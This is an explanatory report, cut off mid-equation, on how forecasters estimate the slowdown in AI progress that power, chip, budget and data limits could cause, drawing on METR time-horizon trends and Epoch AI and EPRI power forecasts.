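# How power and data limits would slow AI progress, and how forecasters estimate the slowdown

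## What a slowdown factor measures

A slowdown factor is the speed of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) under a shortage, divided by the speed that the forecaster would expect without it, so "four times slower" is a factor of 0.25. Developers could run short of electricity, because power grids may not connect new data centres quickly enough, or of training data, because people have written a limited amount of text for models to learn from. The factor depends on what one counts as progress and on the path one expects without the shortage. Forecasters often also use the word "slowdown" for other quantities, which take quite different values in the same scenario.

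### Compute, algorithms and time horizons

Compute is the amount of calculation a developer uses, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Developers use compute to train models, experiment with new methods and answer customers' requests. R&D compute is the portion used for training and experiments. Algorithmic progress, or software progress, is improvement in methods that lets the same compute produce a more capable model. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. For example, if a developer quadruples its compute in a year and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold.

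Those are inputs, and the speed of progress also needs a measure of what comes out. Many forecasters use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks that take skilled people anywhere from a second to 30 hours, timed people on most of them, and had AI models attempt them all. For each model they then fitted the curve

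P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time people need for the task, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The term h is the model's 50% time horizon. On a task of length h, the bracket is zero and the model succeeds half the time. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the hours measure a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to do it, not how long the model works, and the tasks are mostly self-contained software work.

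Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date, and the points lay close to a straight line. This means the horizon doubled at roughly regular intervals, and the length of that interval, the doubling time, describes how fast it grew.

### Four quantities that go by the name of slowdown

Since horizons grow by multiplication, the slowdown factor compares the growth rates of logarithms. Write g for the growth rate of the logarithm of the horizon and T for its doubling time. The factor s is then

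s = g(limited) / g(baseline) = T(baseline) / T(limited)

The baseline trajectory is the path a forecaster expects if the limit never binds. *METR Time Horizons*, an informal forum post, does this kind of calculation for a speed-up. Horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year on the older trend and about tenfold a year on a newer one. The post calls the newer trend twice as fast because log 10 divided by log 3.3 is about 1.9. Dividing 10 by 3.3 would have given a misleading figure of about three.

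Suppose the horizon is 10 hours today and doubles every 4 months on the baseline, and a limit with a factor of 0.5 applies from the first day. Over three years, the baseline horizon doubles nine times, growing 512-fold to 5,120 hours, or about two and a half working years. Under the limit, the horizon doubles every 8 months, so over the same period it doubles four and a half times and grows 22.6-fold to 226 hours, or less than a month and a half of work.

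| Meaning of "slowdown" | Formula | Value in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of speeds at a moment | s | 0.5 |
| Ratio of elapsed times to a milestone | 1/s | 2 (six years to reach 5,120 hours, against three) |
| Delay in reaching a milestone that the baseline reaches after D years | D(1/s − 1) | 3 years |
| Gap in capability after t months | 2^((1 − s)t/T), with T the baseline doubling time | 22.6-fold after three years |

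The ratio of speeds stays at 0.5 throughout, but the delay depends on the milestone chosen and the gap depends on the date. For a nearer milestone of 80 hours, which the baseline reaches after one year, the delay is one year. The gap after one year is only 2.8-fold. After three years, the limited path is where the baseline was 18 months earlier, but it needs three more years to reach the level the baseline has by then, so forecasters could correctly describe it as either 18 months or three years behind. The formula 1/s for elapsed time also assumes that the limit applies from the start. If the limit takes effect partway through, the same factor lengthens the total time by less.

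Comparing hours gained instead of growth rates is even more misleading. In this case, the baseline gains 5,110 hours and the limited path gains 216, which looks like a 24-fold slowdown. The apparent slowdown would keep growing for as long as both paths continued.

### The choice of baseline

METR alone has published several doubling times that a forecaster could start from. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend on an enlarged set of 228 tasks and found 131 days for models since 2023 (interval 107 to 161) and 89 days for models since 2024. METR corrected a statistical mistake that March, after which the figure since 2023 was about 129 days, or a little over four months, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant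 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026. According to a report by The Information, relayed in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the update puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months and the horizon of recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week.

Now take a future in which some limit has stretched the doubling time to 8 months, and divide each baseline by it.

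| Baseline | Doubling time | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 0.85 |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 130.8 days | 0.54 |
| November 2026 update, as Faisal relays it | 3.6 months | 0.45 |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 88.6 days | 0.36 |

Forecasters who use different baselines can describe the same future as a mild slowdown or as a loss of almost two thirds of the speed. Progress at half the speed measured since 2024 would still be faster than the 2019–2025 trend, with a doubling every 177 days.

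The choice of trend also changes the forecast dates. An informal post, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, extends both trends to tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours). AI systems would reach such tasks by the end of 2027 if time horizons double every 4 months, and by the end of 2029 if they double every 7 months. This two-year difference doesn't include the effect of any limits.

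Part of the spread comes from how the doubling time is measured. On METR's older task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, against 131 on the newer one. A forecaster who took a baseline from the newer set and later readings from the older one would calculate a slowdown factor of 0.79 even if progress had not slowed. Other choices matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an informal reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human completion times, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not affect the growth rate, which is a good reason to define the slowdown factor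 by growth rates.

A weakness of the logarithmic scale is that equal steps on it can differ greatly in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from data how difficulty for AI varies with the time tasks take humans, and found almost no increase between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In METR's January table, the horizon is under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about two hours for o3, so the fast trend since 2023 includes this easier range. That may explain some of the trend's speed, and a baseline that extends the trend could be too steep.

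The pace could also fall for reasons unrelated to power or data. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) makes up a sizable part of compute spending and developers can no longer increase its share as quickly. A forecaster who believes this should include it in the baseline. Otherwise, the estimated effect of a power shortage will include a slowdown that would have happened anyway.

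The starting speed is harder to measure outside software benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' estimated success on internal research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam applies his own adjustments to the company's data and estimates that the 80% horizon on real work there is about 16 minutes. He argues that it grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. That slower growth affects a slowdown factor if it persists, though the low level alone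 does not, and a few months of data from one company are weak evidence of a trend. For software tasks of the kind METR tests, the most defensible baseline at present is a doubling time of about four months, which is close to both the fit since 2023 and the newest measurement.

### When the baseline accelerates

All of these baselines are straight lines on a logarithmic scale, but the real path may be bending upwards. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The central measurement is a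 ratio of growth rates on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that share very uncertain. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

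Suppose the baseline speed doubles over the next few years, so that the horizon doubles every 2 months instead of every 4, and a power limit then imposes a factor of 0.6. Progress would run at 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times today's speed, with the horizon doubling every 3.3 months. That is 40% slower than the baseline but still faster than today. Someone watching only the published trend would see the doubling time shrink and might conclude that power had not mattered. A forecaster who extended today's trend as the baseline would also find no slowdown. Their disagreement with a forecaster who used the faster baseline would be about the baseline rather than power.

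When the baseline is accelerating, forecasters also need to say whether they compare the two speeds at the same date or at the same level of capability. If better AI speeds up research, the limited path gets each improvement later, so its researchers have less help from AI at any given date. A comparison at the same date counts this lost help as part of the slowdown, while a comparison at the same level of capability leaves most of it out.

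### Limits that leave the factor at one

A shortage does not delay a milestone that is reached before the shortage begins. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* mentions that growth in compute might slow around 2030, after month-long tasks arrive on either of its two trends. Year-long tasks are twelve times longer, or 3.6 doublings further on. Extending the trends that far, which is further than the post advises, puts year-long tasks in early 2029 on the fast trend and early 2032 on the slow one. A slowdown around 2030 would therefore delay year-long tasks only on the slow trend. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

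Other inputs may also make up for the scarce one. In the invented example above, if compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, effective compute still grows twelvefold as long as methods become six times as efficient each year instead of three. That would be hard to achieve, and harder still if researchers need compute to find better methods.

Developers can also reallocate the compute they already have. A developer that devotes 40% of its compute to R&D could multiply its R&D compute by 2.5 without new chips if it stopped serving customers, but it would lose all its revenue from them. If it had planned to quadruple R&D compute every year, the increase would cover about eight months of growth. Such reallocation mostly postpones the binding date, the date from which the limit makes growth slower than in the baseline.

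A forecaster must first specify what is slowing down, towards which milestone and against which baseline. They then estimate when the limit will arrive and how large it is, and decide whether it is a hard cap, which money cannot relax within the forecast period, or only raises costs. Next, they estimate how much the limit slows compute growth after any reallocation, and how much that slows capability growth after allowing for what other inputs can replace. Last, they estimate when the limit starts to bind, which determines how much of the remaining progress to the milestone happens at the slower speed and therefore how many years of delay the slowdown factor implies.

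## When power would limit AI computing and how far it would slow compute growth

Electricity starts to slow AI development when developers want more of it than they can get. To predict when this will happen, a forecaster has to estimate both how much power AI would use on the baseline trajectory and how much utilities and private plants could supply. Some of the best-known forecasts cover only demand, so they are not enough on their own to predict when power would become a limit.

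### Forecasts from 2024 and 2025

In 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, examined whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. On that trend, a run in 2030 would take 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW). Epoch estimated that by 2030 chips would do four times as much calculation per watt, a switch to shorter 8-bit numbers would double that, and training runs would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times as much power as the Llama run, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW).

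To estimate supply, Epoch assumed that data-centre capacity in the United States would grow 15% a year, from about 40 GW to 90 GW in 2030. Other internet services would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company held a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into a single training run, the run would have about 8 GW. After allowing for uncertainty, Epoch gave a range of 2 to 45 GW for a run spread over several sites and 1 to 5 GW for a run at one site. It concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power was likely to be the first constraint to limit their size.

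Power for the largest runs has been growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, demand would grow from 6 GW to the 8 GW supply in about four months. With only 2 GW, the largest runs would fall behind the trend almost a year and a half before they were due to reach the 2030 level. With 45 GW, they could stay on the trend for another two and a half years after reaching that level. Epoch's range is therefore compatible with power starting to limit the largest runs anywhere from about 2029 to 2033.

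Chip production was nearly as tight a limit as power. Epoch's central estimate was that manufacturers could supply enough chips for a training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP. That is 4.5 times the size the trend predicts, but only about one more year of growth. The estimates ranged from 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP, so chips could limit growth before power does. The scarcest inputs were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two.

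*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, forecast demand in more detail. The largest training runs drew about 100 MW in early 2025. The paper forecast that this would grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, reaching 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and 4 to 16 GW in 2030. It also forecast that all AI data centres in the United States would grow from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW over the same period. The paper does not model limits on supply, and EPRI cautioned that 10 GW runs might not be feasible by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* put the largest runs at about 10 GW by then. Its central view was that scaling could stay on trend until 2030, but it acknowledged that developers might be unable to arrange more than a few gigawatts in time.

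A forecaster can turn a demand forecast into a date by adding a figure for supply:

years until the limit = ln(power available / power used now) / ln(annual growth in power)

Suppose a developer can get at most 5 GW for one training run. Starting from 100 MW in early 2025, the largest runs would reach that limit in early 2030 if their power use grows 2.2-fold a year, or in autumn 2028 if it grows 2.9-fold. Doubling the supply to 10 GW would delay the limit by only eight to eleven months, so an error in the supply figure has a fairly small effect on the date.

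Supply has also grown faster than Epoch assumed in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity in the last quarter of 2025. If half of that was in the United States, as EPRI assumes, American AI capacity had already reached half of Epoch's projection for 2030.

### Power supply in late 2026

The largest AI data centers now have more power than forecasts projected for the largest training run. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November 2026 the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1,037 MW for its computing hardware, ahead of Colossus 2 in Memphis with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. EPRI's growth rates would put the largest training run at between 430 and 720 MW by that date. A site can serve many users at once, so its full capacity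 may not go to training one model, but these figures suggest that site power was not yet limiting the largest runs.

Growth in the size of the largest sites looks slower over the next few years. The largest project under construction on Epoch's list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Going from 1,037 MW to 2,263 MW in about 18 months is growth of 1.7-fold a year, below the 2.2-fold trend. This could be an early sign of a limit on the size of single sites, or it could result from Epoch leaving out projects that haven't started construction. A larger site could still start in time to open in 2029.

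Grid connections are harder to get. In Texas, requests had reached an estimated 474 GW by August 2026 (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is more than five times the Texas grid's record demand. But the chair of the state's utility commission expects that much of this load will never arrive (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). State law now requires applicants to pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, disclose duplicate requests and prove that they control a site. The length of a queue is therefore weak evidence of future demand or of the size of a shortage.

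Politics has made Texas less predictable. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott paused a batch of large grid connections while ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, audited the projects. On 21 September he also told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving permits for data centres, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). The regulator resumed normal reviews in mid-November, and its first permit afterwards appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. The restart applied to environmental permits, and the pause on grid connections was a separate order. ERCOT planned to report its full findings on 10 December, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

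Abbott lost re-election in November. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January 2027 and has promised an immediate moratorium until legislators write stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Data centres also face opposition in other states. In September the board of Loudoun County in Northern Virginia voted to pause new data-centre applications, according to a headline carried with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. In Utah, protests and lawsuits have held up a project that could eventually use 9 GW, according to Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*.

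Developers can avoid the grid by generating their own electricity, and Kern finds that the Texas projects actually being built tend to have both their own power and a customer. A Chevron plant, for example, will supply Microsoft without a grid connection. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but has difficulty delivering it to them. Private generation avoids that problem, but manufacturers of gas turbines have a backlog of several years, according to Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook*.

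### Hard caps and higher costs

Whether any of these limits is a hard cap depends on the forecast's time horizon. A developer that orders a turbine today and waits years for delivery cannot use it to train a model in 2027, whatever it pays. By 2031, the same shortage may only have raised the price. Epoch's 2024 study estimated that a developer willing to pay for new gas or solar plants could get much more power within three to five years. Power supply is therefore close to a hard cap over two years but mostly a matter of cost over five. A legal moratorium is a hard cap where it applies, but developers can build elsewhere, so it would cap the whole industry only if many places adopted one together.

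Power limits at a single site constrain training even less, because developers can train one model across several sites. Google has already trained its Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area. EPRI adds that networks are fast enough in principle to link sites thousands of miles apart, although delays grow with distance and the links need a lot of optical fibre.

Power limits that only raise costs would have a small effect on compute growth. Epoch estimated that by 2030 the equipment to power a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips. If scarcity doubled the price of that equipment, chips and power equipment together would cost 29% more, and a developer with a fixed budget could buy 22% less computing. If compute was growing threefold a year, this one-time loss would equal less than three months of growth. Higher costs would keep growth slow only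 if they kept rising or made investors unwilling to increase their budgets.

Chip factories take longer to build than power plants, so a chip shortage could be harder to overcome than a power shortage. The 2024 estimates put the chip shortage about a year after the power limit, with a wide margin of error. A commenter on an informal forum post about funding expects factory capacity to run short around 2028. Chips would then become a limit at the early end of the range estimated for power, so more electricity might not restore the full baseline speed.

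### From slower power growth to slower compute growth

The compute used in a training run is a product of four quantities:

C = P × E × L × U

Here P is the power of the cluster, E is the number of operations per second that its hardware can perform per watt, L is the length of the run, and U is utilisation, the fraction of the hardware's maximum speed that the run achieves. Because these quantities multiply, their logarithmic growth rates add. In EPRI's example, which uses round numbers, compute grows fourfold a year, runs lengthen 1.26-fold and efficiency rises 1.4-fold, so power must grow 4 / (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27-fold. In logarithms, power accounts for 59% of the growth in compute, efficiency for 24% and longer runs for 17%.

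Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the ten largest models at each date has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.7-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.4-fold and the length of training runs 1.5-fold. Utilisation rose only about 1.1-fold a year in the 22 models with data. Multiplying the growth in ch numbers, speed and run length gives 3.6 rather than 4.2, because Epoch lacks some of the figures for some models. Growth in the number of chips doesn't measure growth in power use, because newer chips draw more power. Nvidia's B200 uses 1,000 watts, against 700 for the older H100.

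Suppose now that power stops growing altogether, while run length and utilisation stay constant. Compute grows only as fast as efficiency, which for leading chips is about 1.4-fold a year. Set against the growth of training compute, the slowdown factor is

s = ln 1.4 / ln 4.2 = 0.23

Any baseline between 4 and 4.6 gives nearly the same result. But a forecaster could also start from OpenAI's stock of compute, which has grown about 2.2-fold a year according to Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI. With that baseline, ln 1.4 / ln 2.2 gives 0.43, so the same cap appears to leave almost twice as much of the original speed.

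Most of the difference comes from mixing dollars with FLOP. Edelman and Ho derived the 2.2 figure from OpenAI's spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Epoch estimates that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing each year, so OpenAI's compute in FLOP grew about threefold. This makes the factor for OpenAI 0.31. Other measures of computing capacity give similar values.

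| Baseline | Growth per year | Factor if power stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | 4.2-fold | 0.23 |
| Computing capacity of the largest site | 3.3-fold | 0.28 |
| OpenAI's compute, converted to FLOP | 3.0-fold | 0.31 |
| All installed AI chips, in computing capacity | 2.3-fold | 0.40 |
| OpenAI's compute, in dollars (mismatched units) | 2.2-fold | 0.43 |

The figure for the largest site comes from Epoch AI, which finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The figure for installed chips comes from *AI in 2030*. Training runs have grown faster than the total stock of chips because they have become longer and used a larger share of those chips. The right measure of a developer's compute for research is its own stock in FLOP, which gives about 0.3. The figure of 0.23 applies only to the size of the largest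 run, and only if the baseline assumes that runs would have kept getting longer.

A complete freeze is an extreme case. If growth in power merely slows, with run length and utilisation constant, the factor is

s = (p′ + e) / (p + e)

where p and p′ are the logarithms of annual growth in power on the baseline and under the limit, and e is the logarithm of annual growth in efficiency. With power growing 2.2-fold on the baseline and efficiency 1.4-fold, compute grows 3.1-fold a year.

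| Growth in power under the limit | Growth in compute | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4-fold a year | 0.30 |
| 1.5-fold a year | 2.1-fold a year | 0.66 |
| 1.7-fold a year | 2.4-fold a year | 0.77 |

The last row matches the planned growth of the largest site up to 2028. It would be a forecast for the whole industry only if developers could not combine sites.

The formula can also estimate the effect of a regional moratorium. Suppose that AI power capacity in the United States would grow 1.65-fold a year, close to EPRI's projections, that Texas would host a quarter of the new capacity (a share invented for this example), and that a ban stopped all of it for a year. Growth in power capacity would fall from 65% to 49%. With efficiency still improving 1.4-fold, compute would grow at 0.88 times its baseline exponential rate that year. The loss would be smaller if some projects moved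 to other states, and growth could exceed the baseline once the ban ended and delayed projects connected. A temporary ban in one state would cause a severe slowdown only if that state's share were much larger.

The growth rate of chip efficiency is the most uncertain number in these calculations. EPRI cites growth of 26% a year across a broad set of chips and 40% for the most widely used AI chips. Its forecast uses 33% to 52%, with the upper end including a switch to 8-bit arithmetic. The factor under a complete freeze falls from 0.30 to 0.23 if efficiency grows 26% a year, and rises to 0.35 at 52%. The switch to 8-bit arithmetic can happen only once, so forecasters should not assume 52% growth indefinitely.

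These figures describe new chips, but a developer's existing hardware improves only as fast as the developer replaces it. When power is plentiful, developers can add new chips and keep the old ones running. Once power is fixed, they have to shut off older chips that still work to run new ones. Suppose a developer's chips are all of the latest kind when the freeze begins. If, in the first year, it replaces the chips that use a quarter of its power with ones that are 1.4 times as efficient, its total compute rises by only 10%. The slowdown factor for that year is 0.08 rather than 0.30. Steady replacement would eventually bring growth back to 1.4-fold a year. A hard cap on power could therefore slow compute growth most in its first years, unless developers scrapped expensive hardware early.

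### Longer runs and compute taken from customers

Developers could respond to a power shortage by running the same cluster for longer, but training runs are already close to the longest worthwhile length. A developer that starts later can use better chips and methods, so a very long run produces a worse model than a shorter one that began after it. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Training runs for the largest language models have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach nine months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

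This limit would probably arrive before the limit on power. If runs stop getting longer and developers do not add chips faster to compensate, growth in training compute falls from 4.2-fold to threefold a year, a factor of 0.77. A forecaster who expects this should include it in the baseline. Against the threefold baseline, a complete freeze in power has a factor of 0.31 for training compute, about the same as for OpenAI's whole stock. Developers could instead keep training compute on its old path by building larger clusters, as EPRI's higher projections assume, but they would then need more power each year and reach the limit on supply sooner.

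The largest run can also grow by taking a bigger share of existing chips. *AI in 2030* estimates that a single frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it lasts. In its 2024 study, Epoch thought that one run might use up to 26% of American AI capacity, or about 13% of the world's if the United States has half of the total. Even if power stopped growing today, efficiency gains and a fivefold increase in share, from 2.5% to 13%, could together keep the largest run growing 4.2-fold a year for about 18 months. The extra chips would have to come from other projects, including the experiments that lead to better methods.

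A developer can protect its research by taking compute from customers instead. Epoch AI describes AI power use as split roughly equally among training, experiments and inference (running finished models). On that split, a developer that stopped serving customers would have 1.5 times as much R&D compute, equivalent to about four months of growth at threefold a year. But *AI in 2030* reports that inference has taken 60% to 80% of compute, in which case stopping it would multiply R&D compute by 2.5 to 5, equivalent to 10 to 18 months of growth. These are upper bounds on how long this could postpone the binding date.

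### Longer lead times

Edelman and Ho expect compute growth to slow even if no resource runs out, because bigger projects take longer to complete. They argue that because returns are so uncertain, investors will fund a tenfold expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next, rather than increase spending a thousandfold at once. Each wait includes the lead time, from planning a project to deploying the model it produces. Lead times grow because each larger expansion involves something that takes longer to build.

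| What the developer must do | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
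| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

From these estimates, Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. They project that OpenAI's stock of compute, roughly $15 billion in 2025, would reach a trillion dollars around 2030 if it grew 2.2-fold a year. Longer lead times would delay that to around 2035.

It may seem odd that the delay is five years, since going from $15 billion to a trillion is less than two tenfold increases. The reason is that the delays accumulate. The published dates fit a simple rule in which each step that used to take a year now takes a year plus all the lead time added since 2025. Growth that would have taken n years at the old pace then takes

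n + 0.17n² years

The coefficient is half the base-10 logarithm of 2.2. With the slowdown, the stock takes 10.1 years to reach a trillion dollars, compared with 5.3 years without it. Under this rule, the slowdown factor starts at 1, falls to 0.5 once the stock has grown tenfold, and is about 0.35 when the stock reaches a trillion dollars.

That factor applies to dollars. Over the whole period, the stock grows at about half its former speed in dollars. If the price of computing keeps falling at its usual rate, the stock in FLOP grows at about 0.64 times its former speed, because lead times slow the growth in spending but do not stop each dollar from buying more compute over time.

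Edelman and Ho acknowledge that the model is rough. When discussing its uncertainty, they say lead time grows by 8 months per tenfold expansion, not a year, and consider 4 months plausible. Under the rule above, 8 months would put the trillion-dollar cluster in about 2034 and 4 months in about 2032. They also note that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when such projects typically take one to two years, and that developers can apply for permits before they have funding. But the model may also omit some bottlenecks that would lengthen lead times, such as the time needed to train enough construction workers.

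The lead-time model's weakest assumption is that investors wait for one site to open before funding the next. If a company starts each new site before the last one has opened, long lead times delay the first results but do not reduce the number of sites that open each year afterwards. Companies appear to be doing this. New Carlisle, for example, is the largest operating site and is still expanding towards 1,925 MW in 2028, while Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have sites of more than 1,600 MW under construction. The computing capacity of the largest site has also kept doubling every seven months. The model describes what would happen if investors became cautious, which they had not done by late 2026.

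### When budgets stop growing

Investors do not have unlimited money, though, and the informal forum post *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) works out what happens when budgets stop growing. Nesov compares the systems used to train leading models: about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2022, 100,000 H100s in 2024, and 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips expected at Abilene in 2026. Their total speed rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. The cost rises 2.35-fold a year, from $4–5 billion for the 2024 system to $22–28 billion for Abilene. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody would fund unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

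Once spending on the largest system levels off, its compute grows only as fast as computing per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. Nesov calculates that this is 3.7 times slower than the pace from 2022 to 2028. Repeating that period's roughly 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. Computing per watt, which sets the pace when power is fixed, happens to grow at about the same rate as computing per dollar, but the two could easily diverge.

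In the comments, another forum user estimates the slowdown from chip supply instead. He expects chip production to grow about 1.3-fold a year after the boom and hardware to improve 1.2-fold, so compute would grow 1.56-fold a year, which he puts at 2.8 times slower than today. He suggests that chipmakers' profit margins would collapse once demand growth slowed. Nesov replies that even eliminating those margins would cut the cost of a system by at most about 60%, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Nesov has the better argument on this point because a fall in margins is a one-off gain, but it doesn't settle how fast factories would expand.

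Nesov expected a 2026 system equivalent to 1.1 million H100 chips, which matches the capacity that Kiplinger, using Epoch's data, gives for Colossus 2. For 2028, his trend implies a $140 billion system equivalent to about 15 million H100s, but the planned sites are smaller. The largest on Kiplinger's list for 2030, OpenAI's Stargate New Mexico, would have the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s and cost about $60 billion, and Epoch expects it to be complete in 2028. Adding OpenAI's other large planned site, Stargate Shackelford in Texas, brings the total to 9.7 million H100s and $120 billion. So a developer could come close to Nesov's spending figure only by training across two sites, and would still have about a third less compute than he projected.

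Total spending has not slowed yet. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $224 billion on capital projects in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026), which projected $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. After the companies reported first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware (2026) put their planned spending for the year at $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025. Two more years of growth at that rate would bring the total to about $2.3 trillion in 2028. That sum is so large that Nesov's date for the end of rapid budget growth still looks reasonable, even though spending has kept pace with his trend so far.

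Nesov's assumption that budgets then stop growing is more pessimistic than necessary. If spending on the largest system kept rising 1.3-fold a year, compute would grow 1.8-fold a year and the factor would be 0.47 instead of 0.27. AI revenue could support that growth without the transformation he has in mind.

Compute grows at the lower of the two rates that budgets and power allow, so the tighter limit at a given date sets the slowdown factor. A forecaster who expects both limits should therefore not multiply their slowdown factors. With flat budgets, for example, developers buy about 1.4 times as much computing each year, on chips that do about 1.4 times as much per watt. Their need for power hardly grows, so a cap on electricity would barely slow them further.

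## The estimate if capability growth is proportional to compute growth

If a power limit slows compute growth, the simplest estimate is that capability growth slows by the same proportion. For example, if compute grows at 0.3 of its baseline rate, the logarithm of the time horizon also grows at 0.3 of its baseline rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives this estimate from a short model of AI research and uses it to forecast how much later AI systems would manage long tasks if OpenAI's compute growth slowed around 2028.

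In METR's original paper on time horizons, Kwa and colleagues expected a milder slowdown. They thought limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat" and that more investment in algorithms would partly offset this. In the newer model, algorithms can't provide that offset because finding better ones also takes compute.

### From compute to time horizon

The model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon depend on effective compute:

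Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. F can be any smooth function. The second equation comes from the economist Charles Jones's work on how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

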